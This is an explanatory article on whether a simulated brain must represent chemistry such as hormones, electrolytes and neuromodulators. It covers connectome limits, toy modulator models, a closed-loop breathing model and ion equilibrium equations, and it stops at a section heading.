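# Whether a simulated mind needs the brain's chemistry: hormones, electrolytes, neuromodulators and behaviour

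## What a simulated mind is, and what chemistry a working brain contains

A simulated mind is a computer model of a brain, meant to behave as the original does. Nobody has yet made one of a human brain. Researchers have running models of much smaller nervous systems, mainly those of a millimetre-long worm and the fruit fly. Most of these models start from a map of which neurons connect to which. A living brain also depends on its chemistry. Salts dissolved in the fluid around neurons set their voltages, substances such as dopamine alter how neurons respond to one another, and the blood brings hormones from the rest of the body. The people who build these models have not settled how much of this chemistry a model has to represent, or in what form.

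### Neurons and synapses

At rest, the inside of a neuron is about 70 millivolts more negative than the fluid outside it. The difference comes from ions, which are atoms that carry an electric charge. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep most of the sodium outside and most of the potassium inside, and some potassium leaks back out through channels, taking positive charge with it. Signals from other neurons push the voltage up or down. If it rises far enough, by roughly 15 millivolts in a typical cell, sodium channels open, sodium rushes in, and the inside becomes positive for about a millisecond. Then the sodium channels shut, potassium flows out, and the voltage falls back. This pulse is called a spike, and a neuron that produces one is said to fire. The spike travels down the neuron's output fibre, the axon, to the places where the axon meets other cells.

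Those meeting places are synapses. At most of them, a narrow gap separates the two neurons, and a chemical carries the signal across. The arriving spike opens calcium channels, calcium enters, and small packets called vesicles fuse with the membrane and release a neurotransmitter into the gap. In the fruit fly, the vesicles are around 40 nanometres across and the gap is 10 to 20 nanometres wide, according to *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026). The transmitter crosses the gap, binds to receptors on the receiving neuron and opens channels there. Whether this raises or lowers the voltage depends on the transmitter and the receptor. In the human brain, glutamate usually excites and GABA usually inhibits. Enzymes and transporters then clear the gap for the next signal. A minority of synapses, called electrical synapses or gap junctions, need no transmitter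 because pores join the two cells and current passes directly between them.

### What a connectome records and what it leaves out

A connectome is the map of which neurons connect to which through synapses. To make one, researchers cut a preserved brain into very thin slices, photograph them under an electron microscope and trace each cell from slice to slice with software. People then correct the software's errors. For one female fly's brain and nerve cord, this took 7,010 slices and 155 proofreaders, who put in about 38.6 years of work. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* reports that only 18% of the synapses in that map have an identified cell on both sides. The largest map by number of neurons is of a male fly, published in September in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026).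 *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that it has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections.

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion synapses (Gawrylewski, *The brain, solved*), which puts an accurate simulation far out of reach. A team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024, but it had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan (Schons, *Building Brains on a Computer*).

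A connectome lists the connections between neurons and the number of synapses in each. It does not show how strongly each synapse acts or how readily each neuron fires. Those depend on which receptors and ion channels the cells carry. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) point out in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that electron microscopy captures very little of that information. Januszewski and Jain announce a forthcoming map of the larval zebrafish brain that adds molecular type to structure, which may narrow the gap.

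Fly researchers rely on software that predicts each neuron's transmitter from the appearance of its synapses, and the predictions can be wrong. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned the female fly's map into a running network and left its parameters untuned. The software had labelled a pair of cells called APL as excitatory. In the living fly, APL releases GABA and inhibits the cells it contacts, so the model had APL exciting cells that it should have inhibited.

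The same model also lacked an electrical synapse. In a real fly, a large neuron called the giant fiber triggers the escape jump by driving a motor neuron, partly through gap junctions. The map contains only the 13 chemical synapses between them, which make up 0.5% of the motor neuron's input, and in the model the signal did not reach the motor neuron. Minnick and colleagues then added a connection by hand to represent the electrical synapse. The motor neuron began to respond when the added connection was equivalent to 104 synapses on each side, and it followed the giant fiber spike for spike from 208. The fly maps omit gap junctions, but a connectome can include them, as the original 1986 worm map did with about 600.

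Neurons can also signal to each other without being directly connected. In the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, experimenters activated neurons with light and recorded which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of cells. The responses differed from what the anatomy predicts. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023) attributes part of the difference to neuropeptides, short protein-like molecules that neurons release outside their synapses and that can act on other neurons within seconds. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023) offers a draft map of this second network, which is very dense. The map is inferred from anatomy, the genes each cell expresses and which peptides bind which receptors, so it shows where signals could pass but does not measure them. The signal atlas notes that diffusion may suit an animal as small as a worm,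 but that distance might limit how fast, how strongly and how far such signals act in a mammal's brain.

### Simulation, emulation and two standards of success

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, took the word "emulation" from computer science, where it means running one machine's low-level operations on another. A simulation, in their usage, reproduces a system's outputs, whatever goes on inside the model. An emulation reproduces the outputs by reproducing the internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. They also give a formal version. Let a system have a state *x* that changes from moment to moment under inputs *I*, and let it produce an output *O*:

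*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A model has its own state *X*, rule of change *F* and readout *G*. It simulates the system if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the system if *F* is also the same as the system's rule *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

Taken strictly, this standard is too demanding for any model of a brain. Networks of as few as three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences between the model and the original grow until the two behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model then does something the original might well have done.

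Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between simulation and emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up. An emulation would have the memory or report that there was none. Similarly, a model fitted to the behaviour of a rested and healthy person could match that behaviour closely but mispredict how the same person behaves with a fever or after three drinks, if nothing in the model corresponds to what the fever or the alcohol changes.

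Some writers make chemistry part of the definition of emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on neuromodulation, the action of substances that change how neurons respond to other signals. Their scale runs from no neuromodulation, to a single modulator such as dopamine, to several modulators, to interacting systems with feedback. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons requires that last grade for any biologically faithful emulation and includes hormones among the parts a viable emulation must have. He says no existing model has all the parts on his list. These are working definitions, though, and don't establish that a model without hormones would behave wrongly. Zanichelli and colleagues call the choice of essential variables a strictly empirical question.

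Sandberg and Bostrom rank levels of success for brain emulation, and two of them matter most for chemistry. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of behaviour typical of the species, along with its capacity to learn. A human one would act and learn as people do, without being anyone in particular. An "individual" emulation must resemble one particular brain more closely than any other, and must keep most of that brain's memories and skills. For an animal, they propose that someone who knew the animal should be able to recognise its emulation. The two standards may well require different chemistry, because chemical levels typical of a healthy adult might be enough for a generic human, while a particular person may owe some of their character to atypical levels.

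### The chemical environment

A neuron's chemical environment consists of the ions, signalling molecules, hormones, gases and nutrients that surround it and alter its activity. The main kinds of these substances differ greatly in how far they reach and how long they act.

| Influence | Source | Reach | Timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ions, such as potassium, sodium, calcium and magnesium | The fluid around neurons, which the blood supplies and glial cells help to regulate | Every neuron that the fluid touches | Milliseconds during a spike; seconds to days for background levels |
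| Fast transmitters, such as glutamate and GABA | Vesicles at the end of an axon | Mostly one synaptic gap, tens of nanometres | Milliseconds |
| Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin | Small groups of neurons with widely branching axons | For one release of dopamine, up to 20 micrometres in simulations that Sandberg and Bostrom cite; the branches cover large parts of the brain | A half-life of 100 milliseconds for that release; effects on neurons can last minutes or longer |
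| Neuropeptides, such as oxytocin | Larger vesicles in neurons | Beyond the synapse, over distances that vary with the peptide and the tissue | Seconds to hours in the worm, according to Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Hormones, such as cortisol and insulin | Glands and other hormone-releasing cells | The whole body, through the blood | Minutes to weeks |
| Gases, chiefly nitric oxide | Neurons and the lining of blood vessels | 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres, straight through cell membranes | Seconds for the gas; longer for some of its effects |
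| Glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells | Transmitters that they release, and their uptake of ions and transmitters | Nearby neurons, and farther by calcium waves that pass from one glial cell to the next | Seconds or more for the calcium waves |

The rows sort influences by route, and one molecule can take several. Noradrenaline is a neuromodulator when neurons release it in the brain and a hormone when the adrenal glands release it into the blood. Oxytocin likewise acts as both a neuropeptide and a hormone.

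Neuromodulators, neuropeptides and gases use volume transmission, in which molecules diffuse through the fluid between cells and act beyond the synapse. That fluid fills about a fifth of the brain's volume, in channels about 20 nanometres wide, and the winding path slows large molecules more than small ones. *Endocrine cybernetics* (2022) explains that a peptide's range also depends on dilution, barriers in the tissue and enzymes that break it down. A wiring diagram therefore can't show how far a peptide will travel. Nitric oxide, which Sandberg and Bostrom misname nitrous oxide, is small and passes through membranes almost unhindered.

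In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom counted about 10 major transmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, with new ones still being discovered every year. Small animals also have many such substances. The genome of *C. elegans* encodes over 300 neuropeptides, about one for every neuron in its body, and biochemists have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs. The brain also receives glucose and other nutrients, oxygen, salts, hormones and possibly immune signals from outside. Sandberg and Bostrom put the body's small molecules at 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, most of which change over seconds or longer. They expected this body chemistry to be fairly simple to model compared with the neurons.

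A scan of preserved tissue would probably miss the momentary state of much of this chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom list calcium levels, emptied vesicles and diffusing neuromodulators among the things a scan may lose, and they expect the loss to cause amnesia for the period just before the scan.

### Three questions that often run together

Disputes about chemistry in a simulated mind tend to mix up three questions. Dopamine will do as an example for all of them.

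If a model of the brain needs the actual chemicals, such as dopamine, then a computer without them could never behave as the brain does, however good its program. Further questions about digital models would then be pointless.

A simulated mind may need a variable to represent a substance in the brain. The variable is a number in the computer's memory that the program uses to calculate how each neuron responds. The computer doesn't contain the substance itself, as a brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom describe models at several levels of detail. At the electrophysiology level, the model includes numbers for ion concentrations and the state of modulation. The next finer level adds concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules.

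A model can build in a chemical's effect as a constant as long as the behaviour of interest does not depend on changes in the chemical's level. In the fly network of Minnick and colleagues, each connection has a plus or minus sign, according to the transmitter that the sending neuron is thought to release. The sign is the model's only representation of acetylcholine or GABA, and it stays the same for the whole run. For the fly to learn to avoid an odour, Minnick and colleagues added a rule by which dopamine signals weaken certain synapses while the fly forages. When the behaviour does depend on changes in a chemical's level, the number representing its effect has to change during the run, either on a timetable set from outside or in response to the model's own activity. Whether a constant is enough depends largely on scale separation, the condition under which one can predict large or slow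 behaviour without tracking small or fast details.

If a hormone changes behaviour, a model has to account for that effect somehow, but that does not mean the hormone must be physically present, or even that its level must vary. Likewise, showing that a computer can do without dopamine molecules does not show that its program can leave out dopamine's effects.

The test for all three questions is the model's behaviour and the cognition it reveals: what the model remembers, how it learns and which choices it makes. Whether a model that passes would also be conscious is a further question. Sandberg and Bostrom give it a separate level on their scale, "mind emulation", but don't examine it, and Zanichelli and colleagues also set it aside. Some philosophers hold that experience depends on the brain's material as well as its organisation. They could be right even if a model with no real chemistry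 behaved exactly like a person.

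## When a chemical can be held constant in a simulation

Representing a chemical as a constant takes the least computation, and it is often good enough. That depends on how much the chemical's level changes during the run and how much those changes affect behaviour. A model of one neuron and one neuromodulator is enough to illustrate both conditions.

### Fixed, scheduled and coupled simulations

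The model has two equations:

*r* = *g*(*m*) × max(0, *I* − *θ*)

d*m*/d*t* = (*h*(*r*) − *m*) / *τ*

In the first, *r* is the neuron's firing rate in spikes per second, *I* is its input and *θ* is its threshold. max(0, *I* − *θ*) is the amount by which the input exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. The modulator's level, *m*, sets the gain *g*(*m*), which is how steeply the firing rate rises with the input. In the examples below *g*(*m*) = 1 + *m*, so the neuron fires twice as fast at *m* = 1 as at *m* = 0.

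The second equation gives how fast *m* changes over time *t*. If the neuron kept firing at rate *r*, the modulator would settle at the level *h*(*r*). The larger the time constant *τ*, the longer this takes.

In a fixed simulation, *m* keeps one value, chosen before the run, and the second equation is not used. In a scheduled simulation, *m* follows a schedule *s*(*t*) set from outside the model. The level can vary widely, but the neuron's activity cannot affect it. A coupled simulation runs both equations together, so the modulator and the neuron's firing affect each other. A large model can mix the three, for example by fixing magnesium, scheduling a drug and coupling dopamine.

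### How fast the chemical changes

Suppose the neuron fires steadily, so that *h*(*r*) stays at some level *H*. The second equation then has the solution

*m*(*t*) = *H* + (*m*(0) − *H*) e^(−*t*/*τ*)

and by time *t* the modulator has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*) of the distance to its new level. The table takes a time constant of one hour, an input 10 units above threshold and a modulator that starts at 0 and heads for 1.

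| Time since the change | Distance covered | Firing rate (spikes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.0 |
| 1 minute | 1.7% | 10.2 |
| 10 minutes | 15% | 11.5 |
| 1 hour | 63% | 16.3 |
| 8 hours | Over 99.9% | 20.0 |

A simulation that holds *m* fixed at 0 is hardly wrong for a one-minute episode, but over a working day it ends up with half the correct firing rate. Whether a modeller can treat a chemical as constant therefore depends on how long the simulation has to run. Sandberg and Bostrom reason this way about the growth of new neurons in the adult brain. Because this growth takes more than a week, they think an emulation could probably ignore it if the emulation only had to work faithfully for a few days and did not have to form truly long-term memories.

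The same approximation appears in published models of hormones. *Onset, timing, and exposure therapy of stress disorders* has an equation of this form for cortisol's slow effect on the production of CRH, another stress hormone. As the ratio of the fast timescale to the slow one approaches zero, the slow variable becomes a constant for the fast part of the model.

At the other extreme, *τ* is very short. The toy neuron adjusts its firing at once, so the comparison here is with how quickly its input changes. If the modulator reaches *h*(*r*) long before the input has moved, the model can set *m* = *h*(*r*) throughout:

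*r* = *g*(*h*(*r*)) × max(0, *I* − *θ*)

The modulator's level has disappeared as a separate variable. Take *h*(*r*) = *r*/40 and write *x* for the amount by which the input exceeds the threshold. Then *r* = (1 + *r*/40)*x*, which rearranges to *r* = 40*x*/(40 − *x*). An input of 8 above threshold gives 10 spikes per second, and an input of 20 gives 40. With no modulator the rates would be 8 and 20. All the chemical does now is bend the neuron's response curve upwards, and somebody who measured that curve in living tissue would have captured the modulator's effect without knowing that the modulator existed. (The formula holds only for *x* below 40. Beyond that *m* would grow without limit, whereas real release has a ceiling.)

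Biochemists routinely use this step to simplify reaction equations. *A method of 'speed coefficients' for biochemical model reduction* traces it back at least to Briggs and Haldane, and credits Tikhonov with the basic mathematical justification. That justification applies in the limit where the fast variable becomes infinitely fast compared with the slow ones. For a real substance, the result is therefore an approximation whose error depends on the gap between the two speeds.

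Between the extremes, *m* has to change during the run. If the time constant is an hour and a conversation lasts an hour, the modulator's level changes substantially during the conversation but lags behind the signals that drive it.

### When the neuron's activity drives the chemical

A simulation can set a changing chemical's level from a fixed timetable if the model's own activity has little effect on that chemical, which in the toy model means that *h*(*r*) is nearly flat. A drug that a doctor injects at noon is a reasonable candidate. If activity does drive the chemical, a timetable recorded from one run can still reproduce that run perfectly, but it gives the wrong levels when the input differs.

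Suppose the neuron triggers release of the modulator only when it fires at 15 spikes per second or more, so *h*(*r*) is 1 at or above that rate and 0 below it. Let the input stay at 10 above threshold. If *m* starts at 0, the neuron fires at 10, no modulator is released, and *m* remains at 0. If *m* starts at 1, the neuron fires at 20, release continues, and *m* remains at 1. With the same input, the neuron therefore has two stable states, and its history determines which one it is in. The boundary between them is *m* = 0.5, where the firing rate is 15.

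If the neuron starts in the quiet state and its input doubles, to 20 above threshold, for a limited time, it fires at 20 or more and *m* begins to climb towards 1. With *τ* at one hour, *m* reaches 0.39 after 30 minutes. If the input then returns to normal, the neuron fires at 13.9, which is too slow for release, and *m* decays. If the strong input lasts 50 minutes instead, *m* reaches 0.57. The neuron then fires at 15.7 after the input returns to normal, so release continues and the rate climbs to 20 and stays there. The strong input has to last more than about 42 minutes for the neuron to remain at this higher rate.

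A schedule recorded during the 30-minute run would therefore return the neuron to 10 spikes per second after the 50-minute run, whereas the coupled neuron settles at 20. No fixed value of *m* gives both outcomes either. The problem is worse for a simulated person, because the input depends partly on what the person does and how other people react, so nobody could write the correct chemical schedule for a conversation in advance.

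The two stable states also limit the shortcut for fast chemicals, which sets *m* = *h*(*r*). At an input of 10 above threshold, this gives an equation with two valid solutions, 10 and 20. A single response curve therefore can't replace the modulator, however fast it is, and the model has to track which state the neuron is in.

Feedback also changes how quickly the chemical's level adjusts. A small displacement of *m* from a steady level changes the firing rate, which moves the target *h*(*r*). Let *L* be the amount the target moves per unit of displacement, which is the slope of *h* times the slope of *g* times (*I* − *θ*). The displacement then dies away with a time constant of *τ*/(1 − *L*) rather than *τ*. In the earlier example with *h*(*r*) = *r*/40, an input of 20 above threshold gives *L* = 0.5, so a modulator with a *τ* of one hour has a time constant of two hours. At an input of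 36, *L* is 0.9 and the time constant is ten hours. If firing suppresses the chemical, *L* is negative and the time constant is shorter than *τ*. If *L* exceeds 1, the displacement grows. A substance's clearance time in a dish is therefore a poor guide on its own to whether a model can hold it constant.

### A breathing model run in all three ways

*Eupnea, tachypnea, and autoresuscitation in a closed-loop respiratory control model* (Diekman, Thomas and Wilson, 2017) uses a more realistic model and runs it in each of these ways. The model joins a single pacemaker cell from the brainstem to a breathing muscle, a pair of lungs and a blood supply. Bursts of spikes in the cell make the lungs expand, and oxygen enters the blood. When blood oxygen falls, a sensor increases the excitatory drive to the cell, which is a conductance measured in nanosiemens (nS).

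With the drive fixed, the cell is silent below 0.28 nS, fires in bursts between 0.28 and 0.44 nS, and spikes continuously above that. In the coupled run, the model breathes about ten times a minute while blood oxygen varies between 90 and 110 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) and the drive varies between 0.12 and 0.22 nS. Any constant drive in that range would silence the cell, so a modeller who fixed the drive at its average during normal breathing would get a model that did not breathe.

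Fixing the drive at 0.3 nS does produce about ten bursts a minute, but by a different mechanism. The isolated cell's rhythm comes from a sodium current that slowly shuts off and recovers, and when Diekman and colleagues froze the variable that controls this recovery, the cell could no longer burst. With the same variable frozen, the coupled model still burst about every seven seconds instead of every six, because the rise and fall of oxygen sets its timing. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the model with a fixed drive simulates the breathing rhythm under one set of conditions without emulating it.

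The two models start to behave differently when conditions change. Diekman and colleagues varied the rate at which the body uses oxygen. The coupled model kept average blood oxygen between 80 and 110 mmHg at rates from about 1% to about 154% of the standard rate. With the drive fixed, the model did so only from 61% to 114%.

In a scheduled version, the drive was recorded from the coupled run and played back to the isolated cell, which produced identical bursts. Stretching the recording lengthened the gaps between bursts in proportion. When the recording was compressed to less than 0.8 of its length, the cell burst only at every second peak. Because the recording sets the drive, one made at rest would keep supplying the drive for rest even if the body started to use much more oxygen.

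The coupled model also has two stable states with the same settings. In the first, it breathes normally. In the second, the cell spikes without pause, the lungs barely expand, and blood oxygen stays critically low, which keeps the drive high and the cell spiking. A period of low oxygen or a break in the sensor's signal can push the model from the first state into the second, although it recovers from some drops in blood oxygen below 75 mmHg. Diekman, Thomas and Wilson (2018) later replaced the simulated pacemaker with a living cell, connected in real time to the simulated lungs and blood. This hybrid could sustain the same two states, so they are not just a product of the equations chosen for the cell.

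This model is small and leaves out carbon dioxide, which is normally the main control on breathing. It can't show how much of a human brain's chemistry needs coupling, but it does show that a constant can fail even when it lies within the real quantity's range.

Some of the chemistry in this coupled model is constant. The concentration of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, changes over days and weeks, so it can be a fixed number for a few minutes of breathing, but that number has to be right. In *COVID-19 and silent hypoxemia in a minimal closed-loop model*, Diekman, Thomas and Wilson (2024) tried to simulate patients who had very low blood oxygen without feeling short of breath. Changing the oxygen sensor's strength, threshold and slope by about 20% was not enough to reproduce this condition. Of the properties they varied, the blood's capacity to carry oxygen mattered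 most.

### How strongly behaviour responds

A chemical may vary widely and still be safe to fix if little depends on it. In the toy model, a small change Δ*m* in the modulator changes the firing rate by approximately

Δ*r* ≈ *g*′(*m*) × (*I* − *θ*) × Δ*m*

where *g*′(*m*) is the slope of the gain, meaning how much the gain changes per unit of modulator. Suppose that *m* swings between 0 and 1 every day but that *g*(*m*) = 1 + 0.01*m*. With an input 10 above threshold, the firing rate moves only between 10 and 10.1. A constant of *m* = 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.05 spikes per second, which would disappear in the noise of a real neuron, so this chemical can be a constant in a run of any length.

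However, the size of the response can depend on the neuron's state. In the example with two stable states, a neuron at *m* = 0.49 and one at *m* = 0.51 fire at almost the same rate when the input returns to normal, but one then settles at 10 spikes per second and the other at 20. Whole brains may have such tipping points too. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions, as evidence that very small disturbances can sometimes change behaviour.

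Small effects can also add up across substances. If ten modulators each raise a neuron's gain by 3%, and the effects multiply, together they raise it by 34%. A modeller who removed them one at a time might conclude that none mattered, then remove them all and get a model that behaved quite differently.

### Scale separation and the estimates of 2008

Treating a very slow chemical as a constant, or folding a very fast one into the neuron's response, relies on scale separation. Sandberg and Bostrom explain that when parts of a system differ by orders of magnitude in size, energy or speed, they can become uncoupled. A physicist can predict how the light in a laser builds up and decays without following each atom, and a programmer can treat a computer as handling bits without calculating its electric currents. Turbulent fluids lack this separation, and Sandberg and Bostrom say their large-scale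 behaviour cannot be predicted without also simulating the small scale.

Their roadmap assumes that the brain has at least one such cut-off between single atoms and the whole organ. They suggest that a simplified rule might replace the detailed chemistry inside a synapse, or that concentrations might replace individual molecules. They think it less likely that the activity of whole columns of cortex could replace that of single neurons. They accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if no cut-off existed.

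The toy model already relies on one of these cut-offs, since *m* is a concentration that represents many molecules without tracking each one. This could break down where molecules are few. Sandberg and Bostrom note that synaptic spines, the tiny outgrowths on which many synapses sit, and the control of some genes involve so few molecules that single chance encounters can decide the result. They would add random noise to the model to represent that. A modulator that changes at the same pace as behaviour is a much milder problem. Its timescale isn't separate from that of the activity around it, but adding one variable to the model solves this without simulating every molecule.

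They list eleven levels at which one could model a brain. From level 4 down, each level includes the contents of the previous one.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Mental functions or brain regions as modules |
| 3 | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Individual spikes, and synapses whose state changes |
| 5 | Ion channels, ion concentrations, voltages and the state of modulation |
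| 6 | Concentrations of transmitters and metabolites within parts of cells |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and which genes are active |
| 8–9 | How proteins combine, and where they sit in the cell |
| 10–11 | Single molecules, then quantum interactions |

An informal poll at the 2007 Oxford workshop behind the roadmap produced an apparent consensus on levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at least at first, even if later emulations could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. John Fiala, who had introduced the levels, expected that capturing an individual brain would take at least level 4. He thought it would probably take level 6 or finer to capture everything that ion channels and the cell's internal signals contribute to computation. Other participants wanted at least level 5 for individual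 brains.

People who agreed on the favoured range of levels, "4 to 6", could still disagree about whether dopamine should be a constant. Level 4 has no separate entry for modulation, so a modulator's influence has to be built into the properties of neurons and synapses, much as it is built into *g*(*m*) when *m* is fixed. At level 5, the state of modulation is part of the model and can change.

Sandberg and Bostrom also rated how likely an emulation was to need various complications and how hard each would be to add. These are some of the ratings.

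| Feature | Likelihood that an emulation needs it | Difficulty if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term changes in synapses | Very likely | Minor |
| Transmitters and neuromodulators not yet discovered | Very likely | Minor |
| Ion channels not yet discovered | Very likely | Minor |
| Volume transmission | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| The body's chemical environment | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| Growth of new neurons and remodelling of connections | Somewhat likely | Medium |
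| Glial cells | Possible | Minor |

Sandberg and Bostrom call these estimates informal, and no calculation or experiment supports them. The ratings also concern whether a feature belongs in the model at all, so a "very likely" for neuromodulators does not mean their levels must vary. "Minor" seems optimistic. It reflects the view that new modulators would resemble known ones, but elsewhere in the roadmap they say that modelling all modulatory interactions is probably crucial, and that turning them into quantitative models is a sizeable challenge.

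One obstacle to better estimates is measurement. To decide whether a modulator can be held constant, a modeller needs to know something like its *g*, *h* and *τ* in a behaving animal. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues reported that available molecular sensors covered only a small fraction of the hundreds of known modulatory signals. They proposed starting with small animals such as the worm, larval zebrafish and fruit fly. Researchers would collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individuals, build detailed models, and find out which details can be left out.

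### Choosing the level of detail by testing

Sandberg and Bostrom expected trial and error to show where the cut-off lies. Researchers would emulate a small part of the brain at several levels of detail and compare each version with the original. If a coarse version matched the original in the functions that matter at that level, that would be evidence of scale separation for that part, even if other details differed.

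Randal Koene, who attended the workshop, has since developed this idea with Charl Linssen in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (2025). They assume that emulation will work and ask how much detail is worth including. Each added variable may make the model more accurate, but it also requires more data, storage and computing, and the time needed to fit the model rises steeply as the number of interacting variables grows. Halving the time step also roughly doubles the computation. They define fidelity as how closely the emulation's behaviour matches that of the original person, or of a typical brain, and propose looking for the highest fidelity that a given budget allows.

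The proposed tests cover two levels, network activity and behaviour. Tests of network activity would compare firing rates, the intervals between spikes, correlations between neurons and responses to stimuli. Tests of behaviour would come largely from psychology: finding a way through a maze, remembering which letter appeared several steps back in a sequence, naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, retelling a story and recalling personal memories. The emulation should match the original person's profile rather than score highly, so if the person had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too.

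Researchers could use such tests to find out whether a chemical can be held constant, by running the same model with the chemical fixed and then coupled, and checking whether any result changed by more than the person's own results vary from day to day. But Linssen and Koene report that no standard set of tests exists, that nobody has established which scores would be adequate, and that even a comprehensive set would be necessary but not sufficient to establish fidelity. They add that some processes, such as those involved in cell metabolism, may affect behaviour in ways that are very hard to detect without tests designed for them.

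Linssen and Koene see a case for giving the first tests directly after the upload, before life as an emulation can change the person's goals and personality. That timing is sensible for checking the scan but poor for checking slow chemistry. A modulator with a time constant of one hour moves only 15% of the way to a new level in ten minutes, so a short early session would give nearly the same scores whether the modulator was fixed or coupled. To tell the two apart, the tests would have to last several hours, with the emulation spending part of that time in conditions that push the modulator away from its starting level.

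## Electrolytes and the excitability of neurons

Electrolytes are the hardest part of the brain's chemistry for modellers to leave out. They set a neuron's voltage, so any model that calculates voltage from ion channels already includes their concentrations, usually as constants. The dispute is over whether these concentrations can be held constant while the model runs.

### From ion gradients to a voltage

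The potassium leak that makes the inside of a neuron negative limits itself. The inside contains about 140 millimoles of potassium per litre (mM) and the fluid outside only 3 or 4, which drives potassium out, but the growing negative charge pulls it back. At one particular voltage the two tendencies balance and there is no net flow. This is potassium's equilibrium potential, and the Nernst equation gives it for any single ion:

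*E* = (*RT*/*zF*) × ln([ion]out / [ion]in)

*R* is the gas constant, *T* the absolute temperature, *F* the Faraday constant and *z* the ion's charge, which is +1 for potassium and sodium, +2 for calcium and −1 for chloride. At 37 °C, *RT*/*F* is 26.7 millivolts (mV).

A resting membrane also lets a little sodium in, and sodium's equilibrium potential is about +56 mV. The actual voltage lies between the equilibrium potentials, closest to that of the ion that crosses most easily. The Goldman equation weights each ion by its permeability *P*:

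*V* = (*RT*/*F*) × ln( (*P*(K)[K]out + *P*(Na)[Na]out + *P*(Cl)[Cl]in) / (*P*(K)[K]in + *P*(Na)[Na]in + *P*(Cl)[Cl]out) )

Chloride's inside and outside concentrations are swapped because its charge is negative. The table's results for both equations assume 140 mM potassium inside the cell. The resting voltage calculation also assumes 144 mM sodium outside and 18 mM inside, with sodium a twentieth as permeable as potassium, and omits chloride.

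| Potassium outside | Potassium's equilibrium potential | Resting voltage | Effect on firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mM | −103 mV | −70 mV | The neuron needs a push of about 15 mV to fire |
| 4 mM | −95 mV | −68 mV | A slightly smaller push is enough |
| 12 mM | −66 mV | −53 mV | The neuron rests at about its threshold, so it may fire without input and then fall silent |

Neurons fall silent at high potassium because of their sodium channels. After a spike, these channels can open again only once the voltage has dropped far enough. If it stays too high, they remain shut and the neuron cannot fire, however strong its input. Physiologists call this depolarisation block. *Interstitial ions* (Rasmussen, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2020), a review of the ions in the fluid between brain cells, reports that spikes begin to fail at roughly 9 mM potassium, and that rises of only 0.5 to 1.5 mM can lift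 a neuron's voltage by about 5 mV. That is more than the table suggests for a rise of 1 mM, but less than the shift in the equilibrium potential.

Calcium outside the cell shields negative charges on the ion channels, so the channels open more readily when its level falls. The same fall also weakens synapses, because transmitter release depends on calcium entering the axon's endings. Magnesium blocks the NMDA receptor, a glutamate receptor that starts many of the lasting synaptic changes behind learning. Extra magnesium hampers those changes in slices of brain tissue, but raising the brain's magnesium in living rats improved learning and memory, so the slice result can't be applied directly to behaviour.

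### The case for constants

Most detailed neuron models still use the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. In these equations, the potassium current is a conductance multiplied by the difference between the neuron's voltage and potassium's equilibrium potential. Programs usually calculate that potential once and keep it fixed. Cressman, Ullah and colleagues (2008), in *The Influence of Sodium and Potassium Dynamics on Excitability, Seizures*, write that a fixed value may be reasonable for the isolated giant axon of a squid but is debatable for the mammalian brain.

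The assumption holds very well for a single spike. According to Rasmussen and colleagues, one spike raises potassium in the nearby fluid by 0.01 to 0.02 mM, which moves the equilibrium potential by little more than a tenth of a millivolt.

Potassium levels in the spinal fluid also differ very little between healthy people. In *Ion concentrations in CSF and serum are differentially and precisely regulated*, Lyckenvik, Forsberg and colleagues (2025) measured five ions in the spinal fluid of 42 people and in the blood of 28 of them. Median potassium in the spinal fluid was 2.90 mM, and the middle half of the group lay between 2.85 and 2.95 mM. By the Nernst equation, a difference of that size shifts potassium's equilibrium potential by less than 1 mV. Potassium in the spinal fluid showed no significant relation to potassium in the blood, which was about 4.2 mM. A model of a particular healthy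 person could therefore probably take its average potassium level from measurements of other people. However, fluid from the lower back can't reveal brief or local changes in the brain, and the case for treating potassium as a constant is weaker when those changes occur.

### Ions in sleep and waking

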